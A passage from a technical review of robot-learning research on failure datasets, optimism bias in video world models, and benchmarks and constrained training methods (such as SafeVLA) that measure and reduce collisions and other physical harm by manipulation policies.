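Lin and colleagues note that their method corrects the arm's movements but doesn't yet handle errors involving the objects. For example, correcting the arm won't bring back a cube that has rolled off the table. The replay check also tests only whether the task succeeds, so in a cluttered scene, a recovery could knock over a glass on its way to the cube and still pass.

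### Turning successes into failures

Pacaud and colleagues built GuardianFail-36k to train the Guardian model. The dataset has about 36,000 examples, half of them successes and half failures. The researchers chose the failure types from existing lists and from an analysis of policy failures in RoboMIND, a 2025 benchmark with data from several kinds of robot.

Some examples come from RLBench, a simulator, where Pacaud and colleagues could change the robot's actions. The rest come from BridgeData V2, one of the real-robot datasets in Open X-Embodiment. Those episodes can't be rerun with mistakes, and the team judged image-editing models too unreliable about physics to add mistakes to the images. They therefore kept the recorded images and changed the data paired with them.

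Suppose a robot moved a carrot from the counter to a plate. For each step of a task, the dataset keeps an instruction and images from before and after. One recording can then give four examples:

| Change | Instruction | Image before | Image after | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Put the carrot on the plate | Carrot on the counter | Carrot on the plate | Success |
| A language model rewrites the instruction | Put the carrot in the bowl | Carrot on the counter | Carrot on the plate | Failure |
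| The first image replaces the last | Put the carrot on the plate | Carrot on the counter | Carrot on the counter | Failure |
| The images swap places and the instruction is reversed | Take the carrot off the plate | Carrot on the plate | Carrot on the counter | Success |

The team also created faulty plans by altering correct lists of steps. A program removes a step, changes the order or inserts a step that contradicts another, or a language model replaces an object or a destination. Guardian then has to judge from the first image and the list whether the plan would work.

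This takes little effort and gives real camera images with known labels. But every movement in the BridgeData V2 half of the method comes from a success, so none of those images shows a robot dropping or crushing anything. Two images also don't show what happened between them, so if the arm hit a person's hand on the way to the plate, the example would still be labeled a success.

Pacaud and colleagues tested Guardian on three sets of real-world examples, without training it on any of them. Guardian judged either a finished step or a proposed plan.

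| Test | Source of the failures | Number of examples | Guardian | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFail, steps | People steering a robot | 153 | 86% | 80% |
| RoboFail, plans | Hand-made | 30 | 70% | 67% |
| UR5-Fail, steps | A policy running on a real arm | 140 | 77% | 77% |
| UR5-Fail, plans | Altered copies of correct plans | 140 | 89% | 85% |
| RoboVQA, steps | A robot, people, and people using a grasping tool | 357 | 85% | 79% |

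Guardian did no better than GPT-4o on the UR5-Fail steps, the only test made up entirely of a policy's own attempts. Half of those examples are successes, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer general models may do better without robot failure data.

Across the four test sets with detailed labels, Guardian recognised 91% of successful steps and 76% of failed ones. It caught 96% of the failures in which the robot made no progress, but only 61% of those in which the robot handled the right object and left it in the wrong place or state. The most accurate version writes out its reasoning first and takes about 4 seconds per judgement. Guardian judges each step only after it ends, so it can prompt another attempt but can't prevent an accident such as a spill.

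### Types of failure and unsafe events

The three datasets divide up failures differently, but their categories largely overlap.

| What goes wrong | ViFailback | FailSafe | GuardianFail-36k | Is it an unsafe event? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan is wrong | Task planning | Not included | Wrong object, wrong place or state, wrong order, missing step, contradictory steps | Not in itself |
| The gripper is in the wrong position or at the wrong angle | Gripper pose | Shift or rotation | Imprecise grasp or push | Only if it hits or spills something |
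| The gripper doesn't open or close properly | Gripper state | Not included | Gripper doesn't close | Only if something falls or breaks |
| The robot acts on the wrong object or leaves it in the wrong place | Task planning or gripper pose | Not a separate type | Wrong object, wrong place or state, mismatch with the instruction | Depends on the object and place |
| The robot makes no progress | Not a separate type | Arm doesn't move | Last image same as the first | No, and stopping may be the safest action |
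| Someone interferes | Human intervention | Not included | Not included | Not in itself, but a person may be close to the arm |

None of the failure types is unsafe by definition. Ye and colleagues say robot data should cover failures caused by excessive contact force, but none of the three lists has a category for them. A model trained on these labels can learn that the gripper was in the wrong position without learning whether it pressed on a sponge or someone's fingers.

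ViFailback may contain some unsafe events. It has 185 episodes of pouring coloured water into a cup and 65 of handling a knife. If the water missed the cup, the annotator probably chose "gripper pose", the same label as for a missed marker. At a minute per episode, someone could watch all 250 and mark spills and dangerous knife movements in about four hours. FailSafe could collect such labels automatically, since simulators can report contacts between objects.

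The datasets also differ in how they treat a motionless arm. One of FailSafe's fault types is an arm that doesn't move, and the recovery moves it along the correct path. In one test, OpenVLA had nearly frozen at the start of a task, and the correction got it going again. But an arm that had stopped because someone was reaching across the table could look much the same to the model. ViFailback has a symbol for holding still, and one of its examples includes the instruction to keep the left arm still until the person stops interfering. Of the corrections in the three datasets, this comes closest to teaching safe behaviour around people.

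### Comparing manufactured and natural failures

To check whether their manufactured failures occurred in realistic proportions, Pacaud and colleagues ran a policy called 3D-LOTUS++ on 92 simulated tasks and labelled three failed episodes from each. The policy's failures fell into the same categories as the manufactured ones, in similar proportions. FailSafe's proportions look plausible in at least one respect, since the arm fails to move in about 20% of its failures, and Zheng and colleagues found that π0.5 attempted no action in 23% of its failed attempts.

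But matching proportions don't show that the individual failures look alike. A better check is to train a model on manufactured failures and test it on other kinds, as Pacaud and colleagues did with different parts of their data. The table gives accuracy averaged over steps and plans.

| Training data | RoboFail | UR5-Fail | RoboVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure data | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Simulated examples only | 69% | 72% | 66% |
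| Rewritten real examples only | 71% | 68% | 77% |
| Both | 78% | 83% | 85% |

Simulated examples alone made the model 9 points worse on RoboVQA, and neither simulated examples nor rewritten episodes helped on their own on UR5-Fail. Combining the two improved results on all three tests by 10 to 13 points, probably because the model needs both the simulator's failed movements and the rewritten episodes' real images. The combined dataset is also larger, which may account for some of the gain.

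In FailSafe's own detection test, its model correctly judged whether a failure had occurred in 91% of examples and named the type in 84%. But the program that generated the training failures also generated the test failures, so these results are weaker evidence of how well the model detects natural failures. The assistance test is more informative because the VLAs made their own mistakes, though only in simulation.

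Pacaud and colleagues also measured how much training a model on failures helps a real robot. They had Guardian check each step while 3D-LOTUS++ controlled a UR5 arm, and the robot could try again up to three times. In half of the runs, a person moved an object or swapped it for the wrong one. Unlike Zeng and colleagues, they also tested the same kind of supervisor without any failure training.

| Supervisor | Successes in normal runs | Successes in disturbed runs |
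|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| Model without failure training | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Model trained on failures | 41 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| Model trained on failures that also writes out its reasoning | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

In disturbed runs, an untrained supervisor accounted for 16 of the 29 extra successes, so more than half of the gain came from checking the result and trying again. In normal runs, the untrained supervisor reduced the number of successes by 6 because it was poor at telling success from failure, while the supervisor trained on failures increased it by 10. This is probably the best evidence that manufactured failures are useful on a real robot, although the test covered only three tasks and one policy.

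Finding out whether natural failures make better training data than manufactured ones would require training one model on each, using the same number of failures, then testing both on failures from a new policy. ViFailback could support a small version of this test. Fifty of its 500 test episodes are π0.5 rollouts, so scoring those separately would show how well training mostly on operators' failures carries over to a policy's failures.

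### Publishing failures that happen anyway

Every laboratory that tests a policy produces natural failures. Pacaud and colleagues say that collecting them by running policies is slow and unsafe and requires manual labelling. Ye and colleagues recommend that laboratories routinely save the failures from their robots' runs. If a test is taking place anyway, saving the recordings takes little extra work beyond labelling them.

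*Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises a post by the AI company Hugging Face about RoboColosseum, a project whose partners plan to release every rollout, including the failures. The project will give researchers access to more than 100 robots, from small tabletop arms to humanoids, in 140 environments. The partners plan to offer 10,000 hours of testing.

At two minutes per attempt, including the reset, 10,000 hours would produce 300,000 attempts. If 40% failed, there would be 120,000 failures, more than seven times as many as in DROID. Labelling them at ViFailback's pace of about a minute each would take 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for one person. Without those labels, the release would have the same weakness as DROID's unlabelled failures, though researchers would know which task each robot was attempting if the logs kept the instructions.

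RoboArena, a project in which laboratories test policies on the DROID robot set-up, lists a 2026 data dump among its public datasets on Hugging Face. If the dump contains complete test runs, it should include many failures by policies trained on DROID and would therefore complement DROID's demonstrations.

Test recordings are also more likely than demonstrations to contain unsafe events, because a policy may not steer around a glass as a careful operator would. As with RECAP's corrections, a note on why someone stopped the robot would help researchers find the near misses.

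## World models that must predict what bad actions do

Recordings of failures can help train a world model, a learned model that predicts what a robot's cameras will show after a given action, even if nobody labeled what went wrong. Training needs only the recorded images and commands. Developers use world models as simulators. The policy proposes an action, the model generates the next second or so of video, and the policy responds to that video with another action. This repeats until a person can judge how the task would have ended.

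A cloned policy can work without bad examples as long as it stays close to what the operators did, but a world model has to predict the results of whatever actions a policy proposes, including mistakes. Training the world model on failures also doesn't teach the robot to copy them.

### Why the cup rises anyway

If every recording of a gripper closing on a cup ends with the cup in the air, a model can predict the ending from the first image and ignore the command. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves a simple version of this. When the data contains only one action per situation, for any predictor of success that uses the action, there is another that ignores it and fits the data equally well.

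This changes if the data also contains the same scene with a loose grip and a dropped cup. A predictor that ignores the action must give both attempts the same chance of success. Its best choice is 0.5, for a total loss of 2 log 2, or about 1.39, under the standard training loss. A predictor that uses the action and gives 0.9 to the firm grip and 0.1 to the loose one has a total loss of only 0.21. The proof covers only what the data determines, and a real network may still learn something about untried actions from similar scenes.

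Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, call the tendency to predict success after a bad action optimism bias. They describe the model's prediction as a product of two parts:

p(video | scene, action) ∝ p_prior(video | scene) × p_residual(video | scene, action)

For example, given the scene alone, a lifted cup might be 19 times as likely as one left on the table, while the loose grip might be 5 times as likely if the cup stays on the table as if it is lifted. The model would still show the cup rising 19 times out of 24, or 79% of the time.

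### How optimism distorts a test

If a policy really succeeds in a share p of its attempts, its success rate inside the world model is

p̂ = s·p + o·(1 − p)

where s is the share of real successes that the model shows as successes, and o is the share of real failures that it also shows as successes. With s = 1 and o = 0.9, a policy that succeeds 80% of the time scores 98%, and one that succeeds 40% of the time scores 94%. The better policy still ranks first, but the gap has shrunk from 40 points to 4, so it takes far more rollouts to detect. The ranking can also reverse if o differs between policies, for instance because one tends to let objects slip and the other misses them by a wide margin, which is easier to depict.

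Training inside the model is riskier. In *Ctrl-World*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) let a policy act inside their world model, had people pick out the rollouts that looked successful, and fine-tuned the policy on those. They report that this improved the policy's success by 44.7%, so enough of the selected rollouts must have been accurate for the training to help. But with p = 0.3, s = 1 and o = 0.5, 100 rollouts would include 30 real successes and 35 failures that look like successes, so more than half of the new "demonstrations" would teach the policy to make a mistake.

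### Measuring optimism

Yang and colleagues tested 12 versions of video and world models. They took successful robot episodes and altered the commands in six ways, such as weakening the grip, releasing too early or overshooting the approach. For models that take text instead of commands, they described the same mistakes in words. Vision-language models then judged whether each generated video still showed success, and agreed with human annotators on more than 85% of held-out samples.

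The table gives some of the results. DreamDojo is a robot world model, and its GR1 versions had further training, mostly on successful episodes from a humanoid robot. The other three are general video models that take text as input.

| Model | Completes the task when the action is good | Shows failure when the action is bad |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | 14% | 49% |
| DreamDojo-GR1, 2 billion | 92% | 23% |
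| DreamDojo, 14 billion | 18% | 13% |
| DreamDojo-GR1, 14 billion | 92% | 13% |
| Wan 2.1 | 58% | 87% |
| Happy Horse | 96% | 56% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 100% | 36% |

The extra training made the smaller DreamDojo far better at ordinary tasks but halved its score for showing failure. The larger one already predicted success so often that its score didn't change. Wan 2.1's high score may partly reflect poor video. In a pilot study, Yang and colleagues warned that its output was often too implausible to show a recognisable success.

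*MiraBench* assumes, based on basic physics, that the altered commands would fail. Xu, Hu and colleagues ran commands with the same six alterations in a simulator, and 1,196 of 1,680 altered attempts still succeeded. Even at the strongest setting, only 47% failed. Their tasks and settings may have been more forgiving, but some of the predictions that *MiraBench* counts as optimistic could be correct.

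### Which failures repair the model

Xu, Hu and colleagues also tried to repair released models. Their method, CureWM, takes a successful demonstration, alters its commands from some moment onward at several strengths, and executes the results. It then trains the model further on recordings of both failed and successful attempts, so the training data includes pairs of attempts that start the same way and end differently.

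CureWM was tested on Cosmos Policy, which predicts future images, the robot's next actions and a value for how well things will go. On simulated tasks, the released model gave 79% of 484 actual failures a value above 0.5. Its original training data included 300 failed rollouts among 2,000 records, about the same share as in DROID. Showing the model those failures more often lowered the figure only to 78%, while training with CureWM lowered it to an average of 38% over four training runs.

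A separate comparison added the same 580 successful replays with either 140 new failures from the policy itself or 140 failures from altered demonstrations.

| Training data | Failures valued above 0.5 | Average value of failures | Average value of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 79% | 0.594 | 0.597 |
| With the policy's own failures | 67% | 0.545 | 0.559 |
| With altered demonstrations | 47% | 0.463 | 0.587 |

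Training on the policy's failures lowered the values the model assigned to everything, whereas training on the altered demonstrations mainly lowered the value of failures. The comparison somewhat favors the altered demonstrations, because the test failures came from the same six alterations. Most of the demonstrations behind the test failures were also in the original training data. Xu, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't show that policy failures are ineffective in general.

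A low optimism figure can also be misleading. On a set of longer tasks, the model gave only 2.5% of failures a value above 0.5, with or without the repair. But it also gave fewer than 1% of successes a value above 0.5, so it was rejecting nearly everything.

Training on failures can still harm the policy if one network both predicts outcomes and chooses actions. In a simulated kitchen, training Cosmos Policy on failed grasps cut its success at opening a drawer from 28 of 30 attempts to 17, and at closing double doors from 30 to 23. When the network was not trained to reproduce the actions in failed episodes, it succeeded 20 times at the drawer and 30 at the doors. The network had again been cloning bad actions, and leaving those actions out removed only part of the problem.

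Undirected play, in which a person or robot moves objects around without a set task, might be another good source of data. It should show different actions in similar scenes, and the data wouldn't favour a particular task outcome. But unlike CureWM, play rarely repeats the same start with one change. Neither CureWM nor *MiraBench* compared demonstrations with play, so their results don't show how much training on play data would reduce optimism.

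### What DROID's failures contributed

Guo and colleagues trained Ctrl-World on 95,599 DROID episodes, of which they count about 76,000 as successes and 19,000 as failures. DROID's own team reported 3,000 fewer failures, and the reason for the difference isn't clear. Guo and colleagues call the failures crucial for simulating a wide range of outcomes. Ctrl-World doesn't need instructions, which most of DROID's failures seem to lack.

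The Ctrl-World experiments don't isolate the benefit of training on failures. The ablations of the model's main components removed its memory, its frame-by-frame use of commands and its joint prediction of several camera views, but kept the failures in the training data. In a comparison of generated and real video on 256 ten-second clips from held-out episodes, Ctrl-World beat two earlier world models on most measures of image quality.

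Xu, Hu and colleagues' tests on a real Franka arm suggest that the failures in DROID weren't enough to teach a world model to predict failure reliably. They adapted Ctrl-World, which had been trained on DROID, to their own scene using only successful demonstrations of moving a cup. They then gave the model 71 command sequences that had failed on the real arm. In 65 cases, the predicted final images were closer to a recorded success than to the recorded failure. We can't tell whether the model was too optimistic from the start or became so during the adaptation, but a developer adapting a world model to a new kitchen would probably also use only successful demonstrations.

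They then trained one copy on 31 successful episodes and another on those episodes plus 90 failed and 24 successful replays with altered commands. On 30 held-out failures, the first copy's predictions looked like successes 27 times and the second's 10 times. Adding only the 24 successful replays didn't help in the one evaluation where they tried it, so the failures probably mattered. Three people who watched predictions for 15 of the held-out failures judged 8 of the first copy's videos and none of the second's to be successes, while the automatic measure counted 13 and 6. Both measures show an improvement, but the automatic one overstates how often the models wrongly predict success.

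NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 may also have used DROID's failures, but the description of NVIDIA's DROID conversion doesn't identify a Cosmos 3 model trained on them.

### WorldLine's 200 hours of failures

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WorldLine*, collected failures specifically to train a world model. They ran controlled attempts on real robots that ended in missed grasps, slipping objects, unintended collisions or unfinished tasks. These come to about 200 hours, compared with the roughly 60 hours they list for Ctrl-World. They trained the model in three stages:

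1. The model learns how robots and objects move from more than 10,000 hours of robot video, without using the commands.
2. It learns what commands do from more than 2,000 hours of episodes on over ten kinds of robot, including the failures. A program draws each command onto the camera image as a map of where the gripper should be, how it should be turned and how far it should open.
3. A faster version learns to produce similar video in 4 steps instead of 35.

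The failures are ordinary pairs of commands and video with no outcome labels. The second stage also drops the written instruction, which probably helps, since an instruction like "pick up the cup" would hint at how the video should end.

Zheng, Li and colleagues retrained the model without the failures to measure the failures' effect. They scored the predicted video by comparing the robot's outline with the real one, dividing the area both outlines cover by the area either covers. Two outlines of 100 pixels that share 50 would score 50/150, or 0.33. They also used the model for planning in a simulator, where a policy proposed 32 action sequences, WorldLine predicted the result of each, and a vision-language model picked one to execute.

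| Test | With failures | Successes only |
|---|---|---|
| Robot outline, AgiBotWorld (new scenes) | 0.562 | 0.472 |
| Robot outline, DROID | 0.274 | 0.257 |
| Task success, π0.5's proposals | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| Task success, LingBot-VLA's proposals | 62.4% | 51.6% |

The failures made almost no difference to planning with π0.5 but added nearly 11 points with LingBot-VLA. Without planning, π0.5 succeeded 59% of the time and LingBot-VLA 41%, so the weaker policy may gain more because more of its proposals are bad. Perfect predictions would help further, since the selector reached 89% with π0.5 when it used the simulator's actual outcomes instead of WorldLine's predictions.

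The full model scored 0.47 for the robot's outline on failed AgiBotWorld episodes and 0.65 on successful ones. The best competing model scored 0.31 on the failed episodes. The ablation averages failed and successful episodes, so it doesn't show whether the added failures mostly helped the model predict failures. The score also covers only the robot, so a video in which the arm moves correctly but a cup that should fall stays in the gripper would get a perfect score.

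Zheng, Li and colleagues trained WorldLine without DROID, then used DROID to test it on unfamiliar rooms and camera positions. WorldLine scored 0.27, ahead of Ctrl-World at 0.17, even though Ctrl-World had trained on DROID. But WorldLine's lead is modest, because Cosmos3-Nano, a general video model that doesn't follow the robot's commands, scored 0.20. Some of WorldLine's DROID videos were also badly blurred or distorted. The DROID results don't separate successes from failures either.

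Another test checked whether the videos showed the right outcome. On 100 episodes, half of them failures, a vision-language model and a set of fixed rules judged WorldLine's videos correctly 74% of the time, compared with 73% for the best competing model and 50% for guessing. None of these tests has separate results for collisions, so it isn't clear how well WorldLine predicts the failures that matter most for safety.

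### Safety tests inside Veo

Google DeepMind has used a world model to look for unsafe behaviour. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues fine-tuned Veo 2, a text-to-video model, on a large set of robot recordings. The fine-tuned model takes the current image and a series of future arm positions and generates matching video for four cameras.

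The first test of the world model used five ordinary tasks, eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot, and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The whole project included more than 1,600 real trials. The predicted success rates ranked the policies accurately but were lower than the real rates. By the formula above, the model must have shown many real successes as failures. A world model therefore isn't always too optimistic overall, though it may still show some failures as successes.

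They also edited scenes to add unfamiliar objects or backgrounds, then rebuilt those scenes in the real world. For one policy, the correlation between predicted and real success rates across four kinds of change was 0.86. The model correctly predicted that extra objects on the table would lower the success rate least and an unfamiliar object to pick up would lower it most.

The safety tests used generated scenes with a hazard and an instruction, such as a vague request to pick up a bottle when one of several bottles is unsafe. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, discarded scenes where the image or the instruction alone was enough to determine what was safe. The tests also left out plainly dangerous requests, since a separate filter could refuse those without running the policy.

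In one video generated by the world model, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!", and the gripper touched a person's hand on its way to the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop while scissors were lying on it. When these scenes were rebuilt with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways. This is good evidence that a world model can find real hazards without putting anyone at risk.

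Choromanski and colleagues don't report how many scenes they tried or how often prediction and reality matched. Rebuilding only the scenes that looked unsafe also can't reveal what the model missed. If 20 of 200 scenes were really dangerous and the model showed harm in 10 of them, tests on the real robot might confirm all 10 while the other 10 went unnoticed. Estimating the misses would require rebuilding a sample of the scenes that looked safe.

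Both published examples depend mainly on where the arm goes, which the policy's commands largely determine, so the model didn't have to predict whether the laptop's screen would crack. Choromanski and colleagues acknowledge that contact, especially with small objects, remains difficult, and show a video in which an object appears from nowhere. Their rollouts last only 8 seconds, less than half the length of an average successful DROID episode.

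### Pictures of a collision don't show its force

Even a perfect video may not show how hard the robot hit something. If an arm with a moving mass of 5 kilograms hits a surface at half a metre per second and stops in 10 milliseconds, the average force is 250 newtons, above the 200-newton limit in *SafeVLA-Bench*. If padding stretches the stop to 50 milliseconds, the average force drops to 50 newtons. At DROID's 15 frames a second, both impacts are short enough to fit between two frames.

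Steady pressure is just as hard to see in video. Suppose the arm's controller acts like a spring that pushes with 20 newtons for each centimetre between the gripper and its target. A target 1 centimetre below a tabletop produces 20 newtons, and one 10 centimetres below produces 200, but the table stops the gripper in the same place. The two videos could look identical, even if the gripper were pressing on someone's finger.

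The commands differ in these two cases, so the world model receives some information about the force. But if it learns only to predict images, training doesn't reward it for using that information. A developer could train a world model to predict the joint torques in DROID's raw recordings as well as the video, but the model would also need recordings of hard contacts. CureWM gets its bad outcomes by executing bad commands. That is fine for a dropped cup, but for a collision with a person the team would have to use a padded dummy with force sensors.

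## Policies that finish the task and still do harm

World models offer one way to test for harm without causing it, but ordinary robot benchmarks mostly don't measure harm. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) points out that in BEHAVIOR-1K, a large set of simulated household tasks, a robot can hit the furniture or damage the object it is carrying and still get full credit. Several newer benchmarks also record collisions, excessive force and disturbed objects, so they can test whether policies trained on successful demonstrations avoid harm.

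### Collisions on the way to success

In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called SafeLIBERO from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks. In the original tasks, the arm rarely encounters obstacles. SafeLIBERO adds everyday objects to 16 of them, either next to the target or directly in the arm's path, for a total of 32 scenes with 50 episodes each. A collision doesn't end an episode, so a robot can knock over a milk carton and still complete the task.

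The VLA π0.5 succeeded in 57.8% of episodes, but only 17.1% of its episodes were free of collisions. The results don't show how many episodes were both successful and collision-free. Even if every collision-free episode succeeded, 40.7% of all episodes must have succeeded with a collision, so at least 70% of the successes involved one.

Fan and colleagues left existing tasks unchanged and checked each episode against eight limits, including those on force, movement and tilt described earlier. Fifteen of their 18 LIBERO policies succeeded more than 90% of the time but broke a limit in 18% to 28% of episodes. In RoboCasa-365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, nine policies broke a limit in 38% to 56% of their successes. All three tests included versions of π0.5.

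| Test of π0.5 | Success rate | Share of successes that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 96.6% | 22% |
| RoboCasa-365 | 42.3% | 47% |
| SafeLIBERO | 57.8% | At least 70% |

SafeLIBERO counts any collision with an obstacle, whereas Fan and colleagues allow a bystander object to move by up to 5 millimetres, so the last row isn't directly comparable with the others. The kitchen figures may also be unfair to the policies. In the task of moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful episode of every policy broke a limit, so either the task is hard to do gently or the limit is wrong for it.

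The problem also occurs on real arms. Fan and colleagues labelled videos of a small SO-101 arm and found that 4 of its 26 successes were unsafe. Hu and colleagues tested a version of π0.5 trained on DROID, using the same type of arm that DROID's operators used. They ran it on two tasks with obstacles at two levels of difficulty, and the policy drove the arm straight into the obstacles. They published videos of this but no collision rates.

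### What good demonstrations teach

Policies do learn something about safety from good demonstrations. None of the LIBERO policies trained on Fan and colleagues' safety labels, yet the safest policy stayed within every limit in 82% of its episodes. Competence also seems to prevent some harm. Across 18,000 episodes from both benchmarks, 58% of failed episodes broke a limit, compared with 22% of successful ones.

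The most direct evidence comes from *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), which generates collision-free demonstrations in scenes that contain hazards. More diverse demonstrations made policies safer, but the policies still completed tasks more often than they completed them safely. *LIBERO-Safety* concludes by recommending that future data include labelled unsafe events.

The kitchen results are less encouraging because the policies that succeeded more often were no safer. Fan and colleagues tested five policies on the same starting conditions. Success rates ranged from 43% to 82%, but the share of safe episodes stayed between 49% and 52%. Unsafe successes rose with the success rate, from 20% of all episodes to 38%.

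SafeLIBERO is a harsher test than it looks because π0.5 had learned from demonstrations with almost nothing to avoid. An obstacle that is never in the way has almost no effect on the recorded motions. The result shows that policies don't pick up obstacle avoidance as a by-product of learning the task, though demonstrations of people steering around obstacles might still teach it.

### A separate score for harm

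Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, gave a policy practice with hazards and a score for the harm it did. They started with SPOC, which had learned to control a mobile robot with an arm by imitating experts in simulated homes. The robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both in sequence. Zhang and colleagues drew on 150,000 simulated homes and defined five hazards:

- **Corners:** the robot gets stuck in a tight space or keeps hitting its sides.
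- **Blind spots:** it hits something that it saw earlier but can't see now.
- **Fragile collections:** it damages or displaces breakable items near its target.
- **Critical points:** it makes a precariously placed object fall, such as a knife at the edge of a table.
- **Dangerous equipment:** it touches something that it should always avoid, such as a lit stove.

A program checks for these events and assigns a cost of 1 to each violation. If a violation spans several steps, the program assigns the cost to the last step. The reward depends only on the task, and the program totals reward and cost separately.

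The training problem is then to find the policy π that solves

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ b

where J_r is the expected total reward, J_c is the expected total cost and b is the most cost allowed. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. It is hard to solve directly, so Zhang and colleagues use a standard technique that folds the limit into a single expression, the Lagrangian:

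min over π, max over λ ≥ 0, of −J_r(π) + λ(J_c(π) − b)

The multiplier λ acts as a price on harm. After each round of training, the program changes it by

λ ← λ + α(J_c − b)

and keeps it from going below zero. If the policy causes more harm than the limit allows, the price rises, and if it causes less, the price falls.

In an earlier section's example, carrying a cup directly over a laptop had a discounted reward of 0.67, and the detour had 0.55. If crossing the laptop has a cost of 1, the detour becomes the better choice once λ is above 0.12. An engineer who subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward would have to guess that number in advance. SafeVLA's training starts with λ at 0.001 and α at 0.035. If the policy's average cost is 12 and the limit is 2.3, the first update raises λ by 0.035 × 9.7, or 0.34, which is enough to make the detour the better choice.

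Zhang and colleagues compared this with fixed penalties of various sizes. None that stayed within the cost limit had as high a success rate.

### Success and cost after training

The table compares the original SPOC policy with three ways of training it further. FLaRe rewards only success, the second method subtracts the costs from that reward, and the third is SafeVLA. Each cell gives the success rate and average cost per episode.

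| Task | SPOC, imitation only | Reward for success | Costs subtracted from reward | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 43%, 13.5 | 82%, 12.4 | 75%, 4.8 | 87%, 1.9 |
| Pick it up | 86%, 10.3 | 91%, 7.1 | 92%, 7.5 | 93%, 0.4 |
| Find it and pick it up | 14%, 14.0 | 61%, 43.4 | 45%, 18.2 | 64%, 8.1 |

The imitation-only policy, the closest to a clone of good demonstrations, broke a safety rule at least ten times per episode on average. On the combined task, rewarding only success made the robot four times as successful but also tripled the harm. Some of the added harm may come from the robot doing more, since a robot that stops early has fewer chances to hit things.

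SafeVLA had the highest success rate and the lowest cost on all three tasks. Its main claim is that it cut cost by 83.58% and raised success by 3.85% compared with FLaRe. The cost figure is the reduction in total cost across the three tasks, and the success figure is a relative gain, equal to about 3 percentage points.

The policy's cost on the combined task is still 8 violations per episode, and the method is not designed to reduce it much further. Zhang and colleagues set the cost limit b at 20% of the cost that FLaRe settled at. If FLaRe's cost was about the same in training as in the test, the limit for this task was about 8.7, so the policy was within it.

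A limit on expected cost allows some unsafe actions as long as the average stays within the limit. If crossing the laptop earns more reward and the limit is 0.3 crossings per trip, the best policy under the constraint crosses it on 30% of trips. That may be acceptable for bumping a door frame, but not for hitting people. The costs also don't reflect severity, so nudging a radio counts the same as knocking a knife off a table. Zhang and colleagues chose equal costs for simplicity and say that their method could use weighted ones.

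### Outside the training scenes

Zhang and colleagues changed the colours, lighting and materials in the simulated homes. SafeVLA's success rate fell by 1.5 to 4.2 points on average, depending on the task. Its safety cost rose but mostly stayed well below that of the other policies in the unchanged homes. The largest increase was on the combined task, where new colours raised the cost from 8.1 or 9.0 (the paper's tables give different starting figures) to 15.3.

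SafeVLA was also tested on DivScene, a dataset with 81 types of place, such as shops and hospitals. It succeeded 39% of the time with an average safety cost of 1.0, compared with 37% and 10.5 for FLaRe. In another test, unfamiliar goals and instructions made success almost impossible. FLaRe's average cost rose to 71.7, while SafeVLA's was 2.2. SafeVLA often explored cautiously for a while and then stopped moving.

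A test on five new kinds of violation, such as hitting walls and making objects fall, is less convincing. SafeVLA's cost was 0.5, compared with 11.1 for FLaRe, but the original five rules already covered 95% to 100% of these incidents, so the policy had trained to avoid nearly all of them.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the policy on a real two-armed robot that picked up objects. They report that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but provide videos rather than success or collision rates. Other models converted the robot's camera images into object positions, so the test doesn't show that the policy can recognise hazards from real images by itself.

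### Whether the bad examples helped

SafeVLA's policy learned from harm that it caused during training. To test how much the hazards mattered, Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with the same algorithm in simple one-room scenes without them. On the object-finding task, the cost rose from 1.9 to 5.0 and the success rate fell from 87% to 65%. A cost limit therefore helps much less if the policy rarely encounters danger in training. But the one-room scenes were also less varied, which could account for some of the difference, and probably for much of the lost success.

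Fan and colleagues tested labelled examples more directly. They ran the π0.5 model 1,600 times on LIBERO tasks and formed 607 pairs of episodes. Both episodes in a pair started from the same scene and succeeded, but one was safe and the other broke a limit. They then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make the preferred example in each pair more likely relative to the other.

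| π0.5 on 200 test episodes | Success | Safe episodes | Unsafe successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 99.5% | 85.0% | 14.5% |
| After, average of three training runs | 98.7% | 90.8% | 8.2% |

A success label could not have produced this improvement, because it would be the same for both episodes in each pair. The unsafe episodes required no new data collection, since they were already among the policy's recorded episodes. However, the comparison is with the original policy, not with one that cloned only the safe successes, so some of the improvement in the table may have come from the safe episodes alone. The test used new starting positions but the same family of tasks.

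Later methods try to improve on SafeVLA's single penalty. *ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that such penalties leave some violations in place or make the robot too cautious. It learns to estimate which states the robot can still keep safe, then trains for reward within those states and for recovery near their edge. It reports a 57% lower safety cost than SafeVLA on average over five benchmarks, and a success rate 13 points higher. *SafeDojo* (2026) predicts safety costs inside a video world model so that the robot can learn about harm without causing it, though optimism bias could make it underestimate the safety costs of dangerous actions.

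### People, hot liquids and blades

None of SafeVLA's five hazards involves a person. Fan and colleagues also leave out human proximity, heat and actual spills, because their scenes contain no people and those hazards need other signals. Examples of these hazards are the hardest to record on real hardware.

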